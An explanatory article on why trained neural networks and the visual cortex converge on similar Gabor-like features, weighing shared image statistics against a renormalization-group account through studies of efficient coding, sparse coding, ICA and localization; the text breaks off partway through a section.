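# Why different neural networks and brains learn similar features: shared data statistics or renormalization-group universality

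## What needs explaining, and what are the two explanations?

Feature convergence is the finding that separately trained neural networks, or networks and brains, come to represent similar properties of their input. The best-known case is in vision. Many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, respond to a short stripe or edge at a particular place and orientation in the scene. Artificial networks that learn to classify photographs develop first-layer units that respond to much the same patterns, without being programmed to. One explanation is that the learners share the statistics of natural images, a similar architecture and a similar task. The other borrows from statistical physics, where a method called the renormalization group (RG) explains why materials with quite different microscopic details behave alike at large scales.

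### Receptive fields in the visual cortex

A neuron in V1 responds to light from only a small part of the scene. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, mapped these parts in anaesthetized cats. They recorded from one cell at a time with a tungsten electrode while shining small spots of light on the retina. The area where light changed a cell's firing is its receptive field. Light raised the firing rate in excitatory regions of the field, while in inhibitory regions it either suppressed firing or made the cell fire when it went off. They recorded several hundred cells and based their account on 45, which they studied for two to nine hours each.

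Earlier work had shown that cells in the retina have concentric fields, with an excitatory disc inside an inhibitory ring or the reverse. In the cortical fields, the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, often as a long narrow strip with an opposing strip on each flank, and the strips could run vertically, horizontally or obliquely. One cell fired strongly when a vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, fell on its central strip. It did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal, or to a spot large enough to cover the whole field. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by proposing that the effects of light on regions of the same kind add up, while those on opposing regions cancel. The vertical slit fell on the excitatory strip and missed the flanks, while the horizontal one covered a little of the strip and more of the flanks.

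Physiologists call these cells simple cells. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, a 2025 paper, gives the criteria: distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions, roughly linear summation, and a balance between excitation and inhibition under diffuse light. V1 also contains complex cells, which don't meet these criteria and are less sensitive to a stimulus's exact position. The comparison with networks mostly concerns simple cells.

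### The Gabor function

Because simple cells sum light roughly linearly, a weighted sum describes them fairly well. In the notation of Mély and Serre (2016), in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, the response is

$$y = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the image at position $(i,j)$ and $w_{ij}$ is a weight, positive where light excites the cell and negative where it inhibits. The grid of weights is the cell's linear receptive field, or filter. Experimenters estimate it by showing the animal random noise and working out which pixels tend to drive the cell. (Real neurons also saturate, so models usually pass $y$ through a nonlinear function afterwards.)

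For simple cells the weights come out close to a Gabor function, which is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian envelope:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{u^2+\gamma^2 v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}u+\phi\right),$$

$$u = i\cos\theta + j\sin\theta, \qquad v = -i\sin\theta + j\cos\theta.$$

The coordinate $u$ runs across the stripes of the grating and $v$ runs along them. The orientation $\theta$ rotates the whole pattern. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance from one positive stripe to the next, so a small $\lambda$ makes a filter for fine detail. The width $\sigma$ sets how far the envelope extends, and the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\lambda$ sets how many stripes are visible. The aspect ratio $\gamma$ stretches the stripes lengthwise when it is below one. The phase $\phi$ shifts the grating under the envelope. At $\phi=0$ a positive stripe lies in the middle with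 negative flanks, and at $\phi=\pi$ the signs swap. At $\phi=\pi/2$ a positive half lies next to a negative half, which makes an edge detector. Hubel and Wiesel had found all of these arrangements, including a few cells with only two opposing regions.

The formula also reproduces the slit experiment. When $\theta=0$ and $\phi=0$, the stripes are vertical, and a thin vertical line of light through the centre falls only on positive weights. A thin horizontal line crosses alternating positive and negative stripes, and integrating along it gives a response that is $\gamma\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$ times the response to the vertical line. With $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma=\lambda/2$, that is about 0.7%.

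Mély and Serre point out that derivatives of a Gaussian also fit cortical receptive fields excellently. So a theory needs to explain why the filters are localized, oriented and tuned to a band of spatial frequencies, but it gains little by deriving the exact Gabor formula.

### The first layer of a trained network

A convolutional network begins with the same operation. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of weights. The network slides every filter across the image, computes the weighted sum at each position, and then applies a simple nonlinearity, which in most modern networks sets negative results to zero. The designer chooses the number and size of the filters but not their weights, which start as random numbers. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights bit by bit so that the network gives a higher probability to the correct label.

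The standard example is AlexNet, the network that almost halved the error rate for recognizing objects in photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a first layer of 96 filters, each with 363 weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels. The network was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, going through the full set about 90 times. The training objective rewarded correct labels and contained nothing about edges or stripes. After training, the first layer had filters selective for various orientations and spatial frequencies, as well as some coloured blobs.

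That network was too large for a single graphics processor, so its designers split it across two, which exchanged information only at certain layers. The filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely colour-specific. This happened in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, though which processor developed the colour-specific filters varied. The paper attributes this specialization to the restricted connections between the processors.

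Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, measured the resemblance to V1 by fitting a Gabor function to each of a network's 64 first-layer filters. They had trained the network on small greyscale photographs, with an extra filtering stage in front to imitate the relay station between eye and cortex. For the 48 best-fitting filters, the mean correlation between filter and fit was 92.61%. This slightly overstates the match, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the filters and each fit had eight adjustable parameters to match only 49 weights. Some of the filters had more complicated shapes that were not Gabor-like at all. When Bertoni and colleagues removed the extra stage, the layer contained a mixture of oriented filters and round, Gaussian-like ones, closer to AlexNet's first layer.

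So the resemblance is real but partial, at least on the network side. A good explanation should account for the blobs and odd shapes as well as the stripes.

### The claim that features are universal

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the general claim that people now usually have in mind: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They called this claim universality and labelled it speculative. They took it as widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in the first layer, and their own contribution concerned later layers.

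Olah and colleagues looked for two kinds of unit. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other contains smooth variation, which seems to help find an object's boundary against a blurred background. Both kinds appeared in four networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues also reported that a couple of low-level features reappeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet.

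They rightly described this evidence as "anecdotal", because they had looked closely at only a handful of features in a handful of networks and had not counted how often a feature fails to reappear. They also pointed out a problem that affects much of the older work, which is that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. They thought better evidence would come from characterizing a feature thoroughly, showing that it forms in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights builds it each time. In their view, the most persuasive result would be to find a feature first in artificial networks and only afterwards in a brain.

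*Zoom In* uses "universality" for the observation that features recur, while physicists use it for a particular kind of recurrence with a particular cause. Confusing the two meanings can make the observation seem to support the physical explanation already, so "feature convergence" is the safer name for what people have observed.

### Two analogies in one footnote

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) present both explanations in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a physics-like theory of how networks learn is emerging, and they count the similarity of features across networks as one sign of this. In a footnote, they suggest understanding this similarity through the renormalization group, in which most details of a system "wash out" as one zooms out and a few aggregate effects remain. They call convergent evolution another apt analogy, since species that face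 similar problems tend to arrive at similar solutions. They do not choose between the two in the footnote, but they lean somewhat towards the second in the main text, where they say that recent evidence may trace the similarity of representations to structure in the data.

An analogy in a footnote implies little. To compare shared data statistics with renormalization-group universality, we have to state each as an explanation that could be wrong.

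According to the shared-constraints explanation, features converge because the learners share data statistics, architecture and objectives. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because water resists both in the same way. Photographs and natural scenes are full of edges, so a learner with small filters and an objective that makes edges useful will learn edge filters. Sparse coding, which reconstructs each image from a few active units, is the best-developed version of this idea. Differences between learners can still matter under this explanation. Two networks may well learn different features where the constraints leave room, and the features should change if the constraints change.

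The fixed-point explanation holds that features converge because a flow removes the effect of the details in which learners differ. In physics, the flow comes from repeatedly averaging out a system's finest detail, rescaling, and writing down the new description. Most differences between materials shrink at each step, so many materials reach the same description, called a fixed point because the operation leaves it unchanged. These materials form a universality class. This is why a fluid near its critical point and certain magnets share the same exponents, although molecules and atomic spins have little in common. If the analogy holds for learning, the random starting weights, the number of units and perhaps much of the architecture would be details whose effects shrink, and Gabor-like filters would belong to the fixed point. But the analogy doesn't specify the repeated operation in a network,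 so no one can yet calculate anything from it. The operation might be a step of training, a passage from one layer to the next, or a change in the scale of the image.

### Which observations could separate them

Much of the evidence cited for one explanation also fits the other, so it helps to compare what each predicts for possible experiments.

1. **Train the same network again from a new random seed.** Both explanations predict that the features survive. On the first, the seed was never one of the constraints that mattered; on the second, the flow erases it. Robustness of this kind decides nothing, however often people repeat the experiment.

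2. **Change the architecture or the objective and keep the images.** This is less decisive than it looks. If the filters survive, a defender of the fixed point can say that architecture washes out, and a defender of shared constraints can say that the images were doing the work all along. If the filters change, the shared-constraints explanation has the easier time. AlexNet's split into colour and non-colour filters is a small example, since a choice about wiring left a mark on the features in every run. A fixed-point theory would have to treat that wiring as one of the few details that do not wash out.

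3. **Change the statistics of the images.** Here the predictions come apart. An experimenter could remove most of the vertical edges, or keep the correlations between pairs of pixels and scramble everything else. The shared-constraints explanation predicts that the filters shift, and in a direction one can work out from the new statistics. The fixed-point explanation predicts that they stay put under a range of such changes, and then differ in kind once a change is large enough, or of the right sort, to put the system in another universality class. Swapping ImageNet for Places365 does not test this, because both consist of ordinary photographs with presumably similar low-level statistics.

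4. **Look for shared numbers that a flow predicts.** In physics the strongest evidence for a common fixed point is quantitative: one calculation gives exponents that match measurements on very different materials. For filters, the wavelength in pixels cannot play this role, because it depends on the resolution of the image. Dimensionless quantities such as $\gamma$ or $\sigma/\lambda$ could, and so could an exponent for how the number of filters varies with their spatial frequency. A match between two networks is not enough, since two learners fitted to the same photographs would share such numbers anyway. The number has to come out of the flow.

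The third test has a loophole. If the filters change with the data, a defender of the fixed point can always reply that image statistics are among the details that grow under the flow. Physicists can legitimately give this kind of reply because they can calculate, before anyone does the experiment, which details grow (the relevant directions) and which shrink (the irrelevant ones). A theory of features would have to allow the same calculation. If the details can only be sorted afterwards, and every important property of the images turns out to be relevant, then the flow adds nothing to the simpler claim that the features depend on the images.

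## How does efficient coding turn image statistics into Gabor-like filters?

If features converge because learners share their data, we should be able to calculate the filters from the statistics of natural images. The best-known attempt to do this is efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory systems represent natural input with as little redundancy or activity as possible. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, traces the hypothesis to Attneave and Barlow. People usually cite Barlow's 1961 proposal that one job of a sensory system is to recode its input to reduce redundancy.

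Photographs are highly redundant. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so anyone who knows one pixel can partly predict the next. For a set of neurons with responses $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the redundancy is

$$R = \sum_i H(a_i) - H(a_1,\dots,a_n),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average information in bits that a response carries. $R$ is zero when the responses are statistically independent and positive otherwise. Barlow thought that this could explain edge detectors. As Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, put it, he regarded edges as suspicious coincidences. Many pixels along a line change together far more often than they would by chance, and one cell that responds to the edge can stand for all of those changes.

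Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, prefer to think of redundancy reduction as a way of modelling the input, since a system that has found independent responses has also learned how probable each image is. The purpose can't be to save space, at least in V1, which they point out has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres.

### Why pair correlations are not enough

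The easiest redundancy to remove is the correlation between pairs of pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes it by finding perpendicular patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated across images. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its pattern.

Consider four pixels in a ring. Each has variance 1, covariance 0.5 with its two neighbours and covariance 0.25 with the pixel opposite:

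$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.25&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the previous one shifted by a place, because the statistics are the same all the way round. The principal components are:

| Pattern | Waves around the ring | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| ½(1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2.25 |
| ½(1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| ½(1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| ½(1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.25 |

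To check the second pattern, we multiply the top row of $C$ by (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. All four patterns are sampled sine waves that cover the whole ring.

This happens whenever the covariance of two pixels depends only on the distance between them. If $c(d)$ is the covariance at separation $d$, then applying the covariance matrix to a wave $e^{ikn}$ gives

$$\sum_n c(m-n)\,e^{ikn} = e^{ikm}\sum_d c(d)\,e^{-ikd},$$

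which is the same wave multiplied by a number. The principal components of translation-invariant data are therefore Fourier modes, with no location at all. (In a square patch cut from a photograph this holds only approximately, because the patch has borders.)

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field calculated the principal components of 8 by 8 pixel patches from natural scenes. The components were not localized, and most did not look like any known cortical receptive field. The first few appeared oriented, but only because they were made of a few low-frequency waves. They got components that looked the same from noise with random phases and the same amplitude spectrum as natural images. This noise has no edges, so the apparent orientation did not come from edges.

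Correlations between pairs of pixels determine the amplitude of each wave in an image but not its phase, the position of its peaks. An edge consists of many waves of different frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Scrambling the phases removes the edge but leaves all of these correlations unchanged.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, also used a picture of squiggly lines to show that pixel pairs don't capture orientation. They measured the joint distribution of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, then built a new image with similar pair statistics by flipping pixels one at a time. The new image had no lines. When they instead matched the joint distribution of the nine pixels in each 3 by 3 block, short oriented segments appeared. Specifying an orientation takes at least three points, so a learner that uses only pairs will miss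 it.

### Whitening leaves a rotation undetermined

PCA is only one way to remove pair correlations. Whitening is a more general operation that makes the outputs uncorrelated and gives them all variance 1. In the ring, we can whiten the data by dividing the strengths of the four waves by their standard deviations, which are 1.5, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.5.

The whitened data form a cloud with the same variance in every direction, so rotating it leaves the outputs uncorrelated. If $E$ contains the eigenvectors and $D$ the eigenvalues, every whitening matrix has the form

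$$W = R\,D^{-1/2}E^{T},$$

where $R$ is any rotation (or reflection). Four pixels leave six angles free. A patch of 12 by 12 pixels leaves 10,296.

Different rotations give very different filters. With $R$ equal to the identity, the filters are the Fourier waves. With $R=E$, the whitening matrix is symmetric, and the filter for the first pixel in the ring is (1.24, −0.33, 0.09, −0.33). It is local, with a positive centre and negative neighbours. Bell and Sejnowski note that on real images such filters approximate the responses of retinal ganglion cells and of the relay cells between eye and cortex. So pair correlations, together with a preference for local filters, partly explain the concentric fields found before the cortex, but they do not produce the oriented fields of V1.

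Gaussian data have no structure beyond their means and pairwise correlations, so after whitening they form a perfectly round cloud, and nothing in the data determines the rotation. If natural images were Gaussian, efficient coding would predict no particular receptive fields in V1. The oriented filters must therefore come from the higher-order statistics of natural images.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure: a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one image, though the elements differ from image to image. They modelled an image $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, called basis functions, with coefficients $a_i$. The patterns stay the same for all images, while the coefficients change with each. The method minimizes

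$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the code preserves the image. The term with $S$ is the sparsity penalty, which is small when most coefficients are near zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code, and $\sigma$ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. One can also read the penalty as a prior over the coefficients, in which values near zero are common and large values are rare but not negligible.

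To see what the penalty does, compare the codes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Their energy, the sum of squares, is 1 in both cases. With $\sigma=1$, the three penalties that Olshausen and Field tried give the following costs, with the energy itself in the top row for comparison:

| $S(a)$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ | 2 | 1 |
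| $\log(1+a^2)$ | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| $-e^{-a^2}$ | −3.12 | −3.37 |

The energy cannot distinguish the codes, whereas all three penalties favour the one with a single active coefficient.

Both codes can describe the same picture. If only the first pixel of the ring is bright, the pixel code is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the wave code is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The two descriptions differ by a rotation, which whitening leaves undetermined. A uniformly grey ring needs only one wave but all four pixels. The set of patterns that needs the fewest active coefficients therefore depends on which pictures occur.

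Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images before they used natural ones. They built one set from a few random pixels, another from a few gratings and a third from a few Gabor functions. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm recovered the components used to build each set. This is good evidence that it doesn't produce Gabor functions from any input.

Training alternates between two steps. With the basis functions held fixed, the algorithm finds the best coefficients for an image by letting them settle according to

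$$\dot a_i = b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $b_i$ measures how well pattern $i$ matches the image, and $C_{ij}$ is the overlap between patterns $i$ and $j$. The sum reduces a unit's activity when other active units already account for the same part of the image, and the last term pushes the activity towards zero. The algorithm then changes each $\phi_i$ in proportion to the average, over many images, of $a_i$ times the part of the image that the code failed to reconstruct. It also rescales the patterns to keep the variances of the coefficients equal. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the patterns ten times larger and the coefficients ten times smaller.

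For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs to remove the highest frequencies and to flatten the spectrum, because natural images have most of their power at low frequencies. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 patches and reached a stable solution after about 400,000 presentations.

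Nearly all the learned functions were localized, oriented and selective for a band of spatial frequencies. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The learned functions also gave a sparser code than random patterns did at the same reconstruction error, 10% of the image variance. The entropy of a coefficient fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, and its kurtosis, a measure of how peaked and long-tailed a distribution is, rose from 7 to 20.

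A basis function is a pattern that the code adds to a reconstruction, so it need not match the unit's receptive field. Olshausen and Field therefore also mapped the units' receptive fields by measuring their responses to small spots, much as a physiologist would. These fields were very similar to the basis functions but somewhat more restricted in space.

### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski reached similar filters from Barlow's idea of independence. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which models each image $x$ as a mixture $x=As$ of statistically independent causes $s$ and is used to find a matrix of filters $W$ whose outputs $u=Wx$ recover those causes. They had earlier used their algorithm to separate mixed recordings of speech.

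Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function, $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, and adjusts the filters to maximize the joint entropy of the $y_i$. Since every $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the joint entropy is greatest when the values fill the available space evenly, and that requires them to be independent. The update is

$$\Delta W \propto \big[\mathbf{1}+(1-2y)\,u^{T}\big]W,$$

with $\mathbf{1}$ the identity matrix. On average, the filters stop changing when $2y_i-1$ is uncorrelated with every other output $u_j$. As $2y_i-1$ is a curved function of $u_i$, this condition involves higher-order statistics as well as pair correlations.

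Independence and sparsity are closely related. Once the data are white, a rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so the redundancy $R$ can fall only if the entropies of the individual outputs fall. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so reducing $R$ favors outputs that are far from Gaussian, and in natural images these are sparse. According to Loxley, sparse coding becomes ICA if there is no noise and there are exactly as many basis functions as input dimensions. In general, though, sparse coding can use more basis functions than there are pixels and does not require its coefficients to be independent, or even uncorrelated.

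Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four scenes of trees, leaves and similar subjects. The learned filters were localized and mostly oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for the principal components and 4.5 for the local whitening filters, on a scale where a Gaussian has zero. Training from random starting weights gave qualitatively similar results.

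But the filters were mostly tuned to high spatial frequencies, whereas V1 cells cover several octaves. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen and Field's filtered photographs, they obtained basis functions at several scales, much like those from sparse coding. Some of the difference between the two studies therefore came from image preprocessing.

It is less clear that a brain could learn in either way. In the sparse-coding network, the inhibition between two units has to match the overlap of their filters, so a synapse would need information about many weights elsewhere. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge a similar problem with their rule. Both methods are better evidence about which filters suit natural images than about how evolution or development produced them in V1.

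### Comparing the filters with macaque cells

Averages can agree by luck, so comparing whole distributions is a stricter test. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf did this in 1998 in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They took 4,212 calibrated photographs in woods, open landscapes and towns. They ran ICA on 33 to 160 subsets, each containing 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive photographs. They compared the resulting filters with published measurements of simple cells in the foveal area of macaque V1, which handles the centre of gaze.

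A chi-squared test found no significant difference in four properties: spatial-frequency bandwidth (p > 0.26), orientation bandwidth (p > 0.18), aspect ratio (p > 0.47) and length (p > 0.68). For length, the test could compare only the shapes of the distributions, since pixels have no fixed size on the retina. The test was also fairly lenient, because its error bars included the variation between subsets of photographs, and wide error bars make a mismatch harder to detect.

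The preferred spatial frequencies of the ICA filters and simple cells did not match (p < 0.001). The filters clustered near the finest scale the pixels allowed, while the cells were spread over a broad range. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought the most likely remedy was to include time. In a preliminary analysis of video, they found many filters tuned to low spatial frequencies, which were associated with fast movement in the scene.

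They also found too many horizontal and vertical filters. Part of this excess remained when they rotated every patch to a random angle, so that part came from the square pixel grid and not from horizons or tree trunks. A learner's sampling grid can therefore affect its filters even when the images and the objective stay the same.

### Receptive fields that the early models missed

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, made a harder comparison by measuring the full two-dimensional receptive fields of macaque simple cells. Earlier tests had relied on one-dimensional measurements. He showed the animals rapid sequences of gratings and worked out which ones tended to precede a spike. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved, leaving 70 cells.

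Ringach fitted a Gabor function to each receptive field and recorded the widths of its envelope as multiples of the wavelength, $\sigma/\lambda$ across the stripes and $\sigma/(\gamma\lambda)$ along them. Because these widths are dimensionless, they allow a fair comparison between cells and models. A cell with small values has a round, blob-like field, and a cell with large values has a field with several long stripes.

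The cells lay roughly along a single curve from blobs to stripes. Ringach then applied the same analysis to the ICA filters from van Hateren's group and to a set of sparse-coding filters that Olshausen had provided. Both models produced fields with more stripes than the cells had, and neither produced the blob-like fields common in monkey V1, which are broadly tuned for orientation and respond to low frequencies. The early models had explained why V1 has Gabor-like cells but had not reproduced the distribution of receptive-field shapes.

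Later sparse models do better. In 2007, Rehn and Sommer published a network that limits how many units are active, and it reproduced the full range of shapes. The change is mathematically small. A penalty that counts active coefficients is 4 for the code (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), and it penalizes a weakly active unit as much as a strongly active one.

Other models have changed the number of units or the way they cover the image. A code is overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined overcompleteness as a possible strategy for V1. But extra elements do not guarantee new shapes. Bristow and Lucey (2014), in *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding*, describe the common criticism that training on separate patches produces many patterns that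 are shifted copies of each other. This happens because a code that reconstructs each patch on its own needs a separate copy of an edge for each position. Convolutional sparse coding slides each pattern across the whole image, so one copy is enough and the other patterns can take different shapes.

Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, used this method on natural scenes and obtained corners, curves, crosses and centre-surround patterns. They then tested whether such patterns help predict neural responses, using recordings from the upper layer of V1 in two awake macaques that viewed thousands of black-and-white shapes. They kept 781 neurons from one animal and 632 from the other. Models whose first stage used the learned patterns predicted the responses better than models that began with Gabor filters,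 especially for neurons that an earlier study had found to prefer complex shapes.

These results answer Ringach's objection, but they also weaken the original prediction. Sparse coding of natural images can give long Gabor functions, blobs or corners, depending on the penalty, the number of units and the use of convolution. These constraints are reasonable for a learner, but the modellers chose them already knowing the V1 data. A stronger test would be to set the constraints from independent facts about the cortex and then predict the distribution of shapes.

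### How much redundancy do oriented filters remove?

Eichhorn and colleagues questioned whether oriented filters make a code much more efficient. They measured how much more redundancy ICA removes than pairwise decorrelation alone. Whitening can use any rotation, so they chose a random one for the baseline, which produces filters with no regular shape. They used about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from a set of colour photographs on which earlier researchers had reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA.

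Random whitening removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per component from the colour images and 3.13 bits from grey versions. Choosing the ICA rotation removed only another 0.13 and 0.08 bits, or 3.20% and 2.39% of the total. Larger patches gave a similar figure. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier result, and they could not trace the source of the difference because the earlier papers did not explain their estimation procedure clearly.

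They also compared how well the codes compress images, measuring the information needed to reconstruct the pixels to a given accuracy. On this measure, ordinary PCA outperformed ICA by up to one bit per component.

Their strongest evidence against ICA came from a much simpler model. It assumes that whitened patches are spread evenly over all directions, and fits only the distribution of their distances from the origin, using two parameters. Rotating the filters makes no difference to this model, so oriented filters give it no advantage. Yet on new patches, its improvement in fit over random whitening was nearly twice that of ICA for colour images and more than three times for grey ones.

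A likely reason is contrast, because a high-contrast patch tends to make many outputs large at once, whatever the filters, and a low-contrast patch makes them all small. So although the outputs of ICA are uncorrelated, they are not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed the dependence by shuffling each output separately among the patches and then mixing the outputs at random. These mixtures were almost Gaussian, as expected for independent variables, whereas mixtures of the unshuffled outputs were sharply peaked.

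Eichhorn and colleagues did not conclude that higher-order structure is unimportant, since it matters a great deal for perception and estimates of its total amount vary widely. They measured linear filters and had not tested overcomplete sparse codes in the same way. In preliminary work, a model that combined oriented filters with contrast adjustment gave an improvement of about 10%, but contrast adjustment alone came within two percentage points of that.

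This objection is more about why V1 has oriented cells than about whether image statistics can determine their shape. A shallow optimum can still have a definite location, and ICA does find oriented filters from random starting weights. But if the benefit is only about 3%, other pressures on a brain, such as noise or the length of its wiring, could easily outweigh it. Efficient coding would then still derive Gabor-like filters from photographs, but it would be a doubtful explanation of why animals evolved them. Reducing redundancy may not even be the right objective to consider, since AlexNet learned similar filters without it.

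## Why do networks with no efficiency objective learn similar filters?

AlexNet learned oriented filters without any penalty on active or redundant units, so efficient coding can't fully explain why features converge. Either training on classification indirectly tends to make outputs sparse, or learning from images tends to produce such filters under many objectives.

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three convolutional networks as they learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a Gaussian and negative for flat or two-peaked distributions. The average began near zero, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, then levelled off. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters appeared during this rise and sharpened over the rest of training.

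A network trained only on labels therefore still ends up with sparse outputs. The timing doesn't show whether sparsity causes the Gabor filters or results from them, since a Gabor filter gives sparse outputs on photographs however it arose. Ricci and colleagues call the origin of these filters in ordinary training a key question for neural network theory.

Most of the progress so far concerns localization, the concentration of a unit's weights in one small region of the image. Theorists study it in fully connected networks, where every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, because the design of a convolutional network already confines each filter to a small patch.

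### Localized fields from sharp edges

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, made artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. They drew a smoothly varying Gaussian pattern $z$ and passed each pixel through an S-shaped function $\psi$:

$$x_{ij}=\frac{\psi(g\,z_{ij})}{Z(g)}.$$

The gain $g$ controls how sharp the image is. When $g$ is small, $\psi$ is nearly linear over the relevant range, so the image stays blurry and almost Gaussian. When $g$ is large, most pixels saturate at one of two levels, which leaves light and dark regions with sharp edges between them. The constant $Z(g)$ keeps the variance of each pixel at 1.

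The network had to tell apart two classes of image that differed in correlation length, the distance over which pixels tend to agree. One class had a correlation length of a tenth of the image's width and the other a fifth, so the first had finer blotches and the second coarser ones. A network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of the units developed localized fields that detected the coarse images. The others detected the fine images with wave patterns that covered the whole image.

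To measure localization, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

It is 1 when only one weight is non-zero and about 0.001 when all 784 weights are equal. It rose during training for the localized units and stayed very small for the others.

They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same pair correlations as the sharp-edged ones. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit developed a localized receptive field. The architecture and the objective were the same in both experiments, so the localized fields must have come from the higher-order statistics of the sharp-edged images.

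A simplified model with one neuron shows how. On average, its weights change according to

$$\dot w_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\mu}\Big[(c_2^{\mu}+c_4q^{\mu})\sum_j C^{\mu}_{ij}w_j+c_4\sum_{a,b,c}\Delta T^{\mu}_{abci}\,w_aw_bw_c\Big],$$

where $\mu$ runs over the $M=2$ classes, $C^\mu$ is the covariance matrix, $q^\mu=w^TC^\mu w$, and $c_2^\mu$ and $c_4$ are coefficients. The array $\Delta T^\mu$ is the fourth-order cumulant, which contains the correlations among four pixels that pair correlations do not account for. It is zero for Gaussian data. Only the first term then remains, and as the covariance matrix merely multiplies each Fourier wave by a number, the weights settle into a few waves. With the second term included, the field became more localized as Ingrosso and Goldt raised the gain. When they deleted that term, localization disappeared at every gain.

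### The learning equation for one neuron

Four-pixel correlations are hard to interpret. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, found that in this kind of task a much simpler property decides the outcome, namely the distribution of brightness at a single pixel. They made three assumptions about the data:

1. Pixels far apart are nearly independent.
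2. Shifting an image does not change its probability. (The pixels lie on a ring, so there are no borders.)
3. An image and its negative are equally probable.

They regard the first two as defining properties of natural images, and the third as holding once one subtracts the mean.

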